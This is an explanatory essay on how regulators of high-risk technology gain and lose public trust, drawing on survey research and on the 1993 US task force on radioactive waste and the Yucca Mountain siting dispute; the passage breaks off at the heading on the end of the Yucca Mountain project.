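# Managing high-risk technology when public trust in institutions is weak

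## What trust in a regulator is, and how it is lost

Risk regulation is the set of rules and decisions by which public authorities limit the harm a technology may do, as when a nuclear agency licenses reactors or a food agency sets limits on pesticide residues. When a decision is contentious, or after an accident, governments often turn to an advisory body, such as a commission, inquiry, task force or expert committee, which investigates and recommends but does not make the rules. Both regulators and advisory bodies have a harder job if the people they are supposed to protect do not believe them. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power, food, aircraft and vaccines, and now face it with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models know far more about them than outsiders do.

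### Trust, confidence and trustworthiness

Many people find it hard to say what they mean by "trust". An American task force on radioactive waste asked representatives of organisations that dealt with the government's waste programmes what "public trust and confidence" meant. Nearly a third struggled to answer, and the rest mostly talked about honesty and believability (Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, *Earning Public Trust and Confidence*, 1993).

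The task force's own definitions separate trust from confidence, which people often treat as the same thing. Trust is "the belief that those with whom one interacts intend to behave" in a way that takes one's interests into account, even when neither side can "evaluate and/or thwart a potentially negative course of action". Confidence is "the judgment that those with whom one interacts are competent" to do their job and able to keep their commitments, even when that takes considerable effort. An institution is trustworthy if it deserves both trust and confidence, whether or not it receives them.

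People can trust someone without having confidence in their ability, or have confidence without trust. A car owner who needs new brakes may completely trust a kind neighbour who offers to replace them, yet doubt that he can do the work. The same owner may be confident in the skill of a garage's mechanics but suspect that half the items on the bill are unnecessary, because the garage earns more the more faults it finds. The task force thought that trust without confidence was quite possible, and that confidence without trust was possible but less likely. It also held that people can trust a body whose policies they oppose, provided that neither side is actively trying to thwart the other or wants the other to lose every time.

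*Tangled Webs of Trust* (Hawkins, 2024), a study of attitudes to fracking in Britain, also distinguishes "motive-based" trust in a regulator's willingness to protect the public from "competence-based" trust in its ability to do so. These correspond roughly to the task force's trust and confidence. Survey researchers often measure some blend of the two and call it trust, so their findings are seldom as precise as the definitions.

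### Why a regulator needs trust

Few people can check a technical claim about risk for themselves. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, give the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker cannot tell from the sky whether it will rain, so he listens to the forecast. His estimate of the chance of rain then depends on whether the forecaster seems to know more than he does and to be saying what they really think. Eiser and White argue that people judge the risks of nuclear power or vaccines in the same way. This trust is in a role and the system of expertise behind it, and has little to do with knowing anyone personally.

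The public cannot quickly check much of what regulators promise. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force argued that the need for trustworthiness depends on how long an activity takes and how clearly anyone can see whether it has succeeded. If the activity is short and the results are plain, people can often find a substitute for trust. For example, a state worried about trucks carrying nuclear waste through its towns can sign a binding agreement about routes and then watch the trucks. A repository for the waste is harder to check. The task force expected that, even if everything went to plan, our great-great-grandchildren would be the ones to close it, and warned that a slow leak might go unnoticed until the release had become unacceptable. A contract gives people little protection if nobody alive today will be able to see whether it has been broken.

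Trust also matters for a political reason, because people who distrust a regulator can usually delay its work. The task force observed that the American system of divided powers gives opponents many chances to delay or block a project, and opponents in other democracies can use courts, planning inquiries and local elections in the same way. People who trust an agency may still reject a plan they dislike, but they are more likely to see it favourably. The task force compared trust to "money in the bank", because a public that trusts an agency understands an occasional lapse, even if it does not forgive it, and does not challenge every step. It also warned agencies against dismissing the distrust of weak groups, because a group that can be ignored this year may be able to hold up a permit the next.

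Distrust can also make a hazard seem greater. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave readers invented news stories in which an agency dealing with a local risk either responded to residents' concerns or did not. In two of their three experiments, readers of stories about angry, distrustful public meetings rated the risk as greater than readers of calm stories did, although the information about the risk was the same. The setting was artificial, and residents near a real hazard have more information to judge it by. Still, the result suggests that an agency can raise alarm just by handling a meeting badly.

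### Is trust easier to destroy than to build?

The best-known claim about how trust changes is that it builds slowly and can be "destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". The American psychologist Paul Slovic made this claim, which researchers call the asymmetry principle, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). It was part of his broader argument that fights over risk are a side effect of American participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that systematically wear trust away. He rejected the idea that they come from an ignorant or irrational public.

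His evidence came from an April 1992 survey, whose data he later archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Participants read 45 hypothetical news events about the management of a fictitious nuclear power plant. They judged each event as though it were the only one they had heard about, and indicated whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers and by how much. Some events had a good and a bad version. For example, the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments in one version and poor records in the other. The bad events lowered trust more than the good events raised it.

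One explanation lies in how people judge character in general. Eiser and White cite Rothbart and Park's earlier finding that people need more instances of good behaviour to conclude that someone is honest than instances of bad behaviour to conclude that they are dishonest. Everyone expects a plant to keep its records properly, so people learn little from news that it does.

The design allows another explanation, however. Nuclear power frightened many people well before 1992. Participants who already disliked the industry may have taken bad news about it seriously and dismissed good news for that reason. A list of events about a nuclear plant cannot separate this effect from a general tendency to give more weight to bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) examined both explanations in two surveys, covering the nuclear power and food supply industries.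 Both the type of news and the reader's prior trust mattered. Whether the news was good or bad, people who distrusted the industry showed less trust after it than people who trusted the industry. In the nuclear survey, they also rated the good news itself as less positive than trusting readers did.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested the two explanations against each other in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Across the whole sample, bad news outweighed good, as Slovic had found. But British opinion at the time leaned against GM food, and when they separated people by attitude, those with clear views for or against interpreted the events in line with those views. Bad news still outweighed good only among people in the middle. So the asymmetry appears to be real for the undecided, while for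 everyone else much of it reflects opinions they already held.

National polling also fits poorly with the idea that lost trust returns slowly. Biotechnology received a run of bad publicity in Britain in the second half of the 1990s. *Eurobarometer* surveys, sponsored by the European Commission, show that British trust in those managing the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, as Slovic would have predicted. It then rose sharply between 1999 and 2002, which *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* presents as an apparent contradiction of the asymmetry hypothesis. Eiser and White also found in their own research that news about a policy an organisation has put in place affects trust more than news about a single event, whether the news is good or bad. This is mildly encouraging for a regulator, because it can control its policies more easily than it can prevent accidents.

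If people interpret events through the opinion they already hold, a trusted agency can survive a scandal that would ruin a distrusted one, and the distrusted agency gets little credit even when it behaves well. The task force therefore distinguished recovering trust from sustaining it, and argued that recovery takes more effort over a longer period and that an agency should expect less progress from it. Hawkins is more pessimistic. She judges recovery within the lifetime of a particular project, such as a shale gas site, "likely impossible", because people need a long run of experience that confirms the regulator's good conduct. The British polling does not refute this, because a national average can recover in three years while the residents around one drilling site remain as suspicious as ever.

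### Shared values and a record of competence

Researchers have two main accounts of where trust comes from. The first is that people trust those who seem to care about the same things as they do. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and other matters of public safety. It proposes that this willingness comes from salient value similarity, a match between the values a person thinks matter in the situation and the values the decision-maker appears to hold. This would explain why trust and distrust are so hard to change. A resident who believes that an agency puts industry's profits ahead of local health would not change her mind just because the agency had met its inspection targets.

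On the other account, people judge an organisation on its record, asking whether it has the expertise, has performed well before and has done what it said it would do. The task force calls this confidence, and an agency can build it by doing its job well, at least where outsiders can see the results.

Researchers have linked trust to a long list of perceived qualities, and Eiser and White report that statistical analyses reduce the list to about three: knowledge and expertise, care and concern, and openness and honesty. In their own British postal surveys, on the risks of mobile phones and of building on former industrial land, respondents rated scientists and doctors well and business and national government badly. Across this research, politicians and industry score lowest on care and honesty. An agency cannot fix that problem by hiring more experts. The British respondents also placed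 high trust in friends and family as sources on mobile phone risk, even though they generally thought they knew more about the subject than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that people had answered the easier question of whether they trust their friends.

*Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a review by one of the main proponents of the values account, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group surveyed, and that the form of trust people rely on in a given situation matters as much as whether they rely on trust at all. It gives no rule for when values matter more and when competence does. It also notes that most of the evidence comes from surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect. Someone who distrusts a regulator may fear a technology as a result, or may distrust the regulator because it permits a technology they already feared.

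Bearth and Siegrist (2022) suggest in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* that trust matters little when people think they know enough to judge for themselves, or when nobody can tell who is responsible for the hazard. They also note that people may trust an organisation in one role but not in another. For example, someone may rely on a drug company to develop a safe medicine but never accept it as the regulator of medicines.

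The idea that people fall back on trust when they lack knowledge has not held up well. It comes from a 2000 study by Siegrist and Cvetkovich, in which 90 students rated 25 hazards. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, with 1,070 people rating 33 hazards. The participants were students in Germany and the Netherlands and people recruited online in the United States. Those who trusted the authorities more perceived less risk, as in earlier work, but the link was slightly stronger where people felt well informed. It was −0.18 at high levels of felt knowledge and −0.15 at low levels, on a standardised scale where zero means no relationship and minus one a perfect inverse one. An analysis that the researchers had not planned in detail pointed to personal control instead, as trust mattered a little more where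 people felt they had too little say over a risk.

All of these effects are small, and the participants were young, with an average age under 27. Pauer and colleagues' results do not support the hope officials sometimes have that a better-informed public will judge the facts directly and stop worrying about who is presenting them.

### When distrust is the right response

More public trust is not always better. Bearth and Siegrist call the assumption that it is the "trust deficit model" and think risk researchers should drop it. They object that officials and experts decide in advance which sources deserve belief, then treat the public's disbelief as a deficit to correct. Trust is a shortcut for people with limited time, and it misleads them when the source has a vested interest or is incompetent. Even trust in a competent body can have drawbacks. Bearth and Siegrist cite a review of research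 on natural hazards, such as floods and earthquakes, which found that people with more trust in the authorities were less willing to take precautions of their own.

They also doubt that trust is in general decline. The polls they review show trust in national governments rising or holding steady in most European countries in 2017, and stable confidence in scientists in the United States, although Americans' trust in political institutions fell. Hawkins, following the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Ulrich Beck, assumes a general decline. Van der Meer and Hameleers (2025), in *Science and the crisis of trust*, also describe an erosion of confidence in institutions, but place science among the actors people still trust most. The disagreement is partly about which institutions to count. Average trust across institutions is of little use to a regulator, which has to deal with people's trust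 in it and in the industry it oversees.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and to help people place their trust well, not simply to raise the level of trust. If a regulator has come to serve the industry it is meant to oversee, a condition known as regulatory capture, citizens are right to distrust it, and a campaign that persuaded them to trust it would leave them worse off. Alfano and Huijts similarly argue in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance* that warranted distrust protects the person who feels it and may protect others as well. They think such distrust is especially pertinent for members of groups with a history of oppression.

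Alfano and Huijts think an institution has to attend to its reputation as well as behave well. They build on the work of the philosopher Karen Jones, who considered someone who is trustworthy but whom nobody can recognise as such. People who could safely have relied on her have to guess or manage alone, and she goes without the credit and resources that come with being trusted. The same problem can arise in public health. Bearth and Siegrist note that during an outbreak, people's trust in the authorities may influence whether they follow advice as simple as washing their hands, and sound advice does not stop an infection if nobody follows it. Jones uses the term "rich" trustworthiness for a fuller quality that includes being willing and able to show others where they can rely on you.

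According to Alfano and Huijts, an institution can show that it is trustworthy in two main ways. It can disclose its reasoning as well as its conclusions, so that outsiders see which considerations influence its decisions. Or it can ask someone the public already trusts to vouch for it. This gives people a reason to trust the institution, though not a decisive one, and if the institution then disappoints them, they may come to doubt the person who vouched for it.

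Both methods still require the public to believe something. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force suggested that an agency with more power than the people it is dealing with could go further and voluntarily hand some of that power to them. People who can protect their own interests have less need to trust the agency, and the task force thought they would then find it easier to agree on modest joint measures from which trust might eventually grow.

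## The 1993 US task force on trust and radioactive waste

James D. Watkins, then US Secretary of Energy, set up the task force in April 1991 to advise on how his department could strengthen public trust and confidence in its handling of radioactive waste. At first he was concerned with spent fuel from commercial power stations, which the department's civilian waste office had to bury in a permanent repository. In September 1991 he widened the study to include the department's clean-up office, which dealt with the waste and contamination left by nuclear weapons production. By 1993 the clean-up office was spending more than $6 billion a year, nearly a third of the department's budget.

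Todd La Porte, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force, and Daniel Metlay directed its staff. The members all came from outside the Department of Energy. They included two state health officials, a vice-president of the World Wildlife Fund, an engineering company executive, a nuclear engineer, a sociologist and the director of a council of Native American tribes with energy resources. Over 27 months, the task force met eight times in public and heard formal presentations from nearly 100 people. It also commissioned two surveys, one of organisations that dealt with the department over waste and one of the department's own employees and contractors. Its recommendations were unanimous.

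The task force tried to behave as it wanted the department to, by answering anyone who asked about its work and seeking out others who might want to know. It found this expensive, and even choosing where to meet took difficult negotiation. It did not audit the waste programmes or examine technical questions that had no clear bearing on trust.

### The stakeholder survey

In September and October 1992, researchers at Washington State University interviewed 351 people by telephone for the task force. Each represented an organisation that dealt regularly with the department over waste, such as a state agency, a county, a tribe, an environmental group or a company. The names came largely from the department's mailing lists and from people who had commented on its plans. The respondents were therefore an engaged minority, and their answers are weak evidence of what the American public as a whole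 thought.

The interviewers asked respondents how much confidence they had in 14 institutions, on a scale from 1 (a great deal) to 4 (very little). The National Academy of Sciences did best, with an average of 2.02. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force noted that respondents distrusted only Congress more than the department. This is true of the department's headquarters, which averaged 3.115 to Congress's 3.118, though the gap is too small to mean anything. The department's field offices and contractors did slightly better than the news media and the nuclear power industry.

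Confidence in the department varied widely between groups. Of the representatives of environmental and public interest groups, 68% were in the lowest of five confidence bands, compared with 17% of state officials and 9% of local officials. Industry representatives, of whom there were only 16, had no more confidence in the department than government officials did, though they might have been expected to be its allies.

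The interviewers also read out 19 statements about the department, and the task force calculated how closely agreement with each one correlated with overall confidence. The strongest correlation was with "can be counted on to do the right thing", at 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Statements about telling the whole truth and making decisions impartially each scored 0.68. The weakest correlation was with "is too influenced by politics", at −0.23, so people who agreed with that statement had only slightly less confidence than those who did not. The task force used these figures as a guide to what people mean by "confidence", but warned that they do not show what causes it.

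About three-quarters of respondents thought the department was too influenced by politics. Because the complaint was so common, it could do little to separate people with confidence from people without it, so the low figure for politics does not show that political influence was harmless. Statements about skill also came near the bottom of the list. About 58% of respondents agreed that the department had the skills to do its job, but only 29% agreed that it could be counted on to do the right thing. In the task force's terms, the department seems to have had a bigger problem with trust than with confidence.

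Because the ratings were so low, the task force concluded that the department had to recover trust, not just sustain it. The department would have to take steps that would be unnecessary elsewhere and might look like poor value for money, and continue them under successive secretaries. The task force pictured the department on a steep slope, where it could climb a little with great effort but would fall faster after a single slip. After the department badly explained a very small tritium leak at its Savannah River site, a senior manager there called the loss of trust "irreparable".

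The survey only partly supports this account. In it, 39% of respondents said their trust and confidence in the department's waste work had grown over the previous four years, while 27% said it had fallen. Three times as many local officials had gained trust as had lost it, but among environmental groups nearly twice as many had lost trust as had gained it. These answers rely on memory, but they suggest that a distrusted agency can increase trust among some groups within a few years, even as it loses trust among others.

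### Why radioactive waste needs so much trust

*Earning Public Trust and Confidence* uses two grids to show what makes the problem hard. One, which draws on work by the organisation theorists James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, matches types of decision to ways of making them. It classifies decisions by whether people know what each option will lead to and whether they agree on how to weigh the results.

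If people know the consequences and agree on values, officials can calculate the answer, as engineers do when they choose between granite and sandstone for a bridge foundation. If people know the consequences but disagree on values, they have to bargain, as they do over farm subsidies. If they agree on what they want but do not know how to get it, they can proceed by trial and error. The task force's example was deciding whether to decentralise the management of public schools.

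Managing radioactive waste involves both uncertainty and conflict. Nobody can predict precisely how fast radioactive material will escape from a repository over thousands of years. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it and how much to spend on reducing it. For problems of this kind, the task force's grid shows four question marks. Scholars had proposed names for a suitable strategy, such as "inspirational" or "charismatic", but could not link these names to a worked-out method.

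The task force thought managers could at best alternate between bargaining and trial and error. The two can undermine each other, because a bargain commits an agency to dates and procedures, while trial and error requires it to change course when it learns something. The task force thought calculation would work even less well. An agency makes roughly the mistake of relying on calculation when it works out the best technical answer and then tries to persuade everyone to accept it.

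The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 shows how the two approaches can conflict. The task force described the law as a set of four bargains, three of which arose largely from distrust of the department. Environmental groups feared that the department would settle for temporary storage on the surface, so the law committed the country to deep disposal. Electricity companies feared endless delay and expense, so they got a fixed schedule in return for a charge on nuclear power. Almost nobody expected the department to choose a site objectively, so the law required it to compare several and submit to outside review. The department then allowed more public comment than the law required and put considerable effort into answering scientific criticism, and the schedule slipped. The task force thought the department may have broken its promise to the electricity companies by trying to keep its promises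 about science and consultation.

According to the National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), managers of contaminated weapons sites often had to make clean-up decisions without enough scientific and technical knowledge.

The other grid takes the task force's two tests of when people need trust, how long an activity lasts and how clear its results are, and applies them to other kinds of work:

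| | Clear results | Unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| **Short time** | Buying private goods | Social welfare services |
| **Long time** | Building infrastructure | Managing radioactive waste |

The task force thought there might be no viable substitute for trust in managing buried waste, because political, legal and social ways of holding people to account mostly exist for other kinds of task. A shopper who buys a bad kettle finds out quickly and can return it. A new railway takes years, but passengers can see whether the trains run. Managers of a welfare service may not be sure whether it has helped, but they can review it and change it soon afterwards. With buried waste, people can neither see clearly whether disposal has worked nor correct it soon afterwards.

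The task force placed activities in both grids by judgement. Residents can check some parts of radioactive waste work within days, such as the routes that trucks take, so the work does not belong wholly in the worst corner. An agency can therefore reduce the trust it needs by changing how it does the work. The task force recommended studying a repository site in small steps and choosing designs whose safety outsiders could most easily see. Its example was the Swedish plan to rely on robust engineered barriers around the waste.

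### Trust and power

The need for trust also depends on how power is divided. Between parties of roughly equal power, trust mainly saves time and trouble. When one party is much stronger, the weaker one depends on trust, but the stronger one has less reason to earn it because it may believe that a breakdown in trust would not harm it.

The department's own history shows how quickly this can change. For decades, the department and its predecessors kept outside regulators away from the weapons plants. In 1983, evidence emerged that a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was handling hazardous waste badly. Two environmental groups sued, and the court rejected the department's claim that federal waste law did not apply to it. Several states soon asserted their own authority. By mid-1992 the department had reached more than 80 agreements with states and the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Congress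 then gave the states further powers, leaving the department to hope that they would take its interests into account.

The task force used this history to support its advice to take weak groups seriously and hand over some power voluntarily. Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues (2021) warn in *Trust, mistrust and distrust as blind spots of Social Licence to Operate* that institutional trust in nuclear waste management may reflect a large imbalance of power rather than a community's genuine approval. For example, people in a town that depends on a nuclear plant for jobs may say they trust its operator because they see no alternative.

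### What had gone wrong

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force found distrust of the Department of Energy in every sector, including among people who broadly agreed with its policies. Many of the department's employees and contractors volunteered the view that it "has no friends, just temporary allies".

The task force blamed the distrust mainly on the department's conduct. It rejected the idea that the distrust was irrational, or just a wish to keep dangerous facilities out of one's own neighbourhood. Watkins had acknowledged that the department neglected the environment at weapons plants, kept health and safety data secret, misled people about the effects of above-ground weapons tests and often failed to consult the people its decisions affected. The task force accepted that political controversy and media coverage had added to the distrust. The survey could not separate these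 causes, but Watkins's admissions are good evidence that people had real reasons for distrust.

The task force also found that failures in one part of the department damaged trust in the others, while successes did not raise it. Critics of a planned repository for weapons waste in New Mexico pointed to the department's conduct in Nevada, where a different office was in charge. Others doubted that the department could safely move waste from Colorado to Idaho, citing badly managed waste tanks at the Hanford site in Washington state. Nobody, not even the department's own officials, argued that good work at Oak Ridge showed the department could handle commercial waste.

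This resembles Slovic's claim that bad news outweighs good. Slovic was one of the researchers who spoke to the task force in Las Vegas in May 1992. But the task force relied on the arguments people made to it and had not measured whether opinion of one office affected opinion of another. An official may also have kept quiet about Oak Ridge because managing a weapons site is a poor guide to building a repository.

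The task force also found no persuasive evidence that any particular form of organisation sustains or restores trust. A federal advisory panel in 1984 and the congressional Office of Technology Assessment in 1985 had concluded otherwise, but the task force said neither had explained the basis for its view. In a survey, 49% of respondents thought another organisation should take over the department's waste and clean-up work, while 42% disagreed. The task force thought that conduct and results would matter far more than the form of organisation. Its finding means only that the case for reorganising to build trust was unproven, and it took no position on other reasons to reorganise.

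The task force judged the civilian waste office more harshly than the clean-up office. When the civilian office talked about trust, it mostly meant that it should communicate better. It had set up a forum to hear from interested groups before making decisions. The forum met once, in Chicago, to discuss a subject that mattered most to people in Nevada, and the office set the agenda alone. The clean-up office consulted more widely, but had yet to face its most divisive decisions, such as which sites to clean first if money ran short.

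### What the task force recommended

The recommendations cover the department's dealings with outsiders, which the task force linked to trust, and its internal conduct, which it linked to confidence. Both matter, because people who gain access to an agency and find careless work will trust it less. La Porte concentrated on internal conduct when he presented the proposals to the repository programme's expert overseers (*Presentation to the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board*, 1994).

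In each group, the task force marked with an asterisk the steps that an agency would be likely to need only if it had to recover trust. Half of the 26 department-wide measures for dealing with outsiders have an asterisk. So do ten of the 11 extra measures for the civilian waste office, which had more ground to make up. These are some of the main examples:

| Aim | Steps to sustain trust or confidence | Extra steps to recover it |
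|---|---|---|
| **Dealing with outsiders** | | |
| Keep commitments | Review target dates with affected groups and agree how to change them | Warn people as soon as a commitment is in doubt |
| Share power | Open methods, data and assumptions to review before deciding | Fund outside oversight and set up safety review boards |
| Share information | Use the channels people already rely on | Release everything about past practices that may raise questions about health or safety |
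| Improve staff conduct | Train managers and technical staff in public involvement | Make bonuses and promotion depend on it |
| **Internal conduct** | | |
| Do reliable work | Change the schedule before lowering quality | Choose designs whose uncertainties outsiders can see are under control |
| Weigh effects on trust | Estimate how each policy option would affect trust | Publish how the estimates compared with public reactions |
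| Find mistakes | Keep enough skilled staff to check contractors' work | Reward people who discover and correct errors |

The boldest proposal was to create safety review boards made up of department managers and representatives of affected groups. A board could temporarily suspend operations at a facility for reasons set out in advance. At a repository, it would also decide when to seal the site and when the waste no longer needed to be retrievable. Residents would not have to trust the department as much to stop work if something went wrong, because their representatives could help to stop it. The task force did not specify who would appoint the members or how they would vote. Residents' power would depend on those details, since a board with a majority of managers might never suspend anything. The task force expected that Congress would probably have to pass a law to create the boards.

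Outside oversight also takes money, because a county or tribe cannot judge a geological study without its own experts. The task force proposed trust funds and revolving accounts to give overseers adequate and predictable resources. An overseer with an assured income is harder to silence than one that must ask the agency it criticises for money each year. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Recovering Public Trust and Confidence in Managing Radioactive Waste* records similar suggestions from practitioners at a 1991 workshop held for the task force, including a small, independent review group with its own funds, and links between affected communities and universities. It also recommends that the department respond openly to outside experts instead of treating them as a complication that causes delays.

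The task force wanted outsiders to examine the methods, data and assumptions behind the department's analyses, and to help choose which options it studied, before it made a decision. The civilian waste office already invited public comments, but the task force found that these rarely changed the structure of a decision, which the office had settled by the time people could comment. Participants in the National Academy of Public Administration workshop had described the same habit. When a community asked why it needed a facility at all, officials would reply that the meeting was only about how to run it.

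The task force wanted the department to reward honest self-assessment, so that it would find, disclose and fix problems before outsiders discovered them. An employee who reports a mistake can delay a project and embarrass a manager, so the safest course is often to say nothing. The task force praised the civilian office's handling of a warning from one of the department's own hydrologists that earthquakes might affect the groundwater level at the proposed repository. Disclosing mistakes gives an agency's critics more bad news to use, at least at first. The task force assumed, without testing it, that people would react worse if they learned of the mistakes from someone else.

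### A recipe or a menu

The task force insisted that its recommendations were a "recipe" and not a "menu", because it did not want the department to adopt the easy ones and ignore the rest. If the department trained its staff to listen but still made decisions in private, for example, people would soon notice that listening changed nothing. The task force warned that the department would probably lose more trust each time it rejected a recommendation or carried one out half-heartedly.

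This advice is hard to apply strictly. The task force also said that the department need not adopt every measure, or adopt them all at once, because other considerations would sometimes come first. It admitted that it could not predict what would happen if the department left out a tenth or a quarter of the measures. It also listed the minimum subjects for a first policy statement: technical credibility, release of information, accountability for commitments, attention to how decisions affect trust, and willingness to share power. A secretary with limited time could reasonably choose only some items from that list.

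The task force believed that its advice was probably enough for the department to show that it deserved trust, but did not believe that people would then trust it. Some groups opposed the repository or nuclear weapons on principle, and no change in the department's behaviour would win them over. The task force also knew of no federal agency that had adopted such ideas, so there was little experience to learn from.

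A measure that pleased one group could anger another. The task force suggested that the department openly admit when it had favored one group over another, avoid disappointing the same group every time, and later pay special attention to those it had disappointed. These steps would not resolve a conflict between an electricity company that wanted a repository quickly and a state that did not want one at all.

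The policy researcher Markku Lehtonen describes how, from the 1990s, governments sometimes treated trust-building as something of a "magic bullet" in radioactive waste policy that would persuade local people to accept repositories. The task force had explicitly rejected "public acceptance" as a goal and valued trust for its own sake.

### The waste office's reply

The civilian waste office commented on a draft, and the task force printed the office's final comments, dated June 1993, as an appendix. The office said it agreed with many of the ideas. It discussed only those it thought would be ineffective or unaffordable.

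The office objected to several proposals for sharing control. It disagreed with joint audits, in which outsiders would help check the quality of its work, because anyone who took part in an audit could no longer oversee it independently. This is a fair point, since people are poorly placed to criticise a check they helped carry out, but the office's position left the state of Nevada and the affected counties as observers, which they already were. The office agreed that a host community should have a meaningful role in safety review boards, but said that the department was ultimately responsible for safe operation and that any board would have to fit existing law. It also disagreed with a proposal to make all project staff live near the repository site, because many of its scientists also worked on other programmes.

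The task force changed some of its advice in response. It limited the residence rule to people who spent most of their time on the programme, and it dropped a proposal for rival teams of scientists to review each other's work. It kept the joint audits and the safety review boards. It was pleased that the office had not objected to the great majority of the recommendations, and presumed that the office would carry them out. That presumption was optimistic, because the task force had found that the office's earlier statements about trust had not led to a consistent approach.

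The clearest signs of adoption are steps the department had already taken or promised by November 1993. It had negotiated protocols with two Nevada counties, supported local planning for future land use at Hanford, and abandoned plans for underground tests with waste at the New Mexico repository. A National Academy of Sciences panel had criticised the planned tests as lacking a scientific basis. The department had also promised to work closely with advisory boards at individual sites, and Watkins's successor, Hazel O'Leary, had made building trust a prominent part of her plans. These were real changes, but an advisory board can only recommend stopping work, not order it as a safety review board could have.

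### Institutional constancy

The task force delivered its report to a different secretary from the one who had requested it, and a promise about a repository has to outlast many such changes. La Porte and Metlay (1996) took up this problem in *Hazards and institutional trustworthiness*, still asking how public organisations should respond to a "crisis of trust". They name institutional constancy as a critical requirement for recovering trust. The term means that an organisation stays committed to its mission, and to what the mission requires, when circumstances change. La Porte and Keller (1996), in *Assuring institutional constancy*, apply the idea to companies as well as public agencies, and argue that constancy was becoming a more important political requirement for running hazardous systems in the United States.

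People can believe that officials are honest and still doubt that policy will stay the same, as a letter printed with the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force's report shows. In August 1992 Mike Sullivan, the governor of Wyoming, stopped one of his counties from studying further whether to host a temporary store for spent fuel. He was willing to assume that the federal officials he had dealt with were sincere. But he objected that nobody could guarantee that federal policy would be the same in one, five or ten years, and that Congress could rewrite or reject any terms the state negotiated. He also doubted that a "temporary" store would remain temporary. More courtesy or more open meetings would not have resolved his objection, because the officials had no power to bind their successors.

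Several of the task force's proposals would make promises last a little longer, though Congress could still change the law. A trust fund could keep paying for oversight after a secretary had lost interest in it. The department would publish its main policy positions and any planned changes about every six months, so that outsiders could see when its positions had changed. Senior managers would have to meet performance standards on trust, whoever was in charge.

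Constancy must also allow an agency to change its plans, because trial and error requires it to learn. The task force said the department should keep its agreements unless it changed them through an open process settled beforehand. The department had not done this at Hanford in early 1992, when it decided on its own to miss a deadline connected with a plant for turning liquid waste into glass. State and federal regulators eventually accepted the substance of the new plan, but they were still angry that the department had ignored the procedure they had all agreed to use for changing dates.

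## Finding a nuclear waste site with and without consent

Disputes about where to bury nuclear waste permanently are more fundamental than the Hanford dispute over a date, because the hosts' descendants will live with the result for longer than any agency is likely to last. A government can choose a site and overrule objections, or it can try consent-based siting, which means placing a hazardous facility only where the host community or state has agreed to take it. The United States mostly tried to overrule objections. By 2026 it had more than 99,000 tons of spent fuel from power stations at 75 sites in 33 states, and no repository for it.

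### How the search narrowed to Yucca Mountain

A congressional hearing memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026) summarises the bargains in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The Department of Energy would select two repository sites and begin taking spent fuel by 31 January 1998. Customers of nuclear power companies would pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a Nuclear Waste Fund. A state could veto a site, but Congress could override the veto by majority votes in both houses.

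The plan for two sites was political as well as technical. Most people expected the first site to be in the West, so the second was to be in the East, where most of the reactors are. In 1986 the department stopped looking in the East and narrowed the candidates for the first site to three: Hanford in Washington state, Deaf Smith County in Texas, and Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In December 1987 Congress amended the Act so that the department could study only Yucca Mountain. Nevadans called the amendment the "Screw Nevada bill". The two most senior Democrats in the House were from Texas and Washington, and Nevada had no one of that rank.

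Pacific Standard's *Who Wants the Nuclear Waste?* attributes the choice of Yucca Mountain to politics rather than science. That is a fair account of how the site was chosen, but the Department of Energy had ranked Yucca Mountain first in its own 1986 comparison, so the site itself may have been defensible.

Congress also offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once fuel arrived, if the state gave up its right to veto the repository. Nevada refused. It sued, withheld water permits and lobbied in Washington. According to the National Academies' *Societal Issues in Radioactive Waste Management*, it also paid for much of the in-depth American research on public attitudes to nuclear waste. Nevada had an interest in the findings because it opposed the repository, but surveys elsewhere in the United States and abroad found much the same dread of nuclear waste.

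Tuler and Kasperson (2010), in *Social Distrust*, attribute lasting distrust partly to the attempt to coerce Nevada instead of negotiating, Congress's abandonment of the search for a site in the East, and regulators' habit of changing their criteria to fit existing conditions.

### The Wyoming refusal

The 1987 amendment also tried seeking consent on a small scale, by creating a federal negotiator to look for a state or tribe that would volunteer to host a repository or a temporary store. Counties and tribes could take a grant to study the idea without committing to it. Fremont County in Wyoming took one for the study that Governor Mike Sullivan stopped in 1992. His worry that federal policy might change was reasonable, since Congress had rewritten the 1982 Act within five years.

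Sullivan refused at the least binding stage, when the county only wanted more information. He may have expected each step to make the next one harder to decline. Tuler and Kasperson raise the same concern when they ask how early expressions of interest might create pressure against reconsidering. The case also showed that a willing county is not enough if the state refuses. The negotiator never reached an agreement, and Congress let the office lapse in 1995.

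### The end of the Yucca Mountain project

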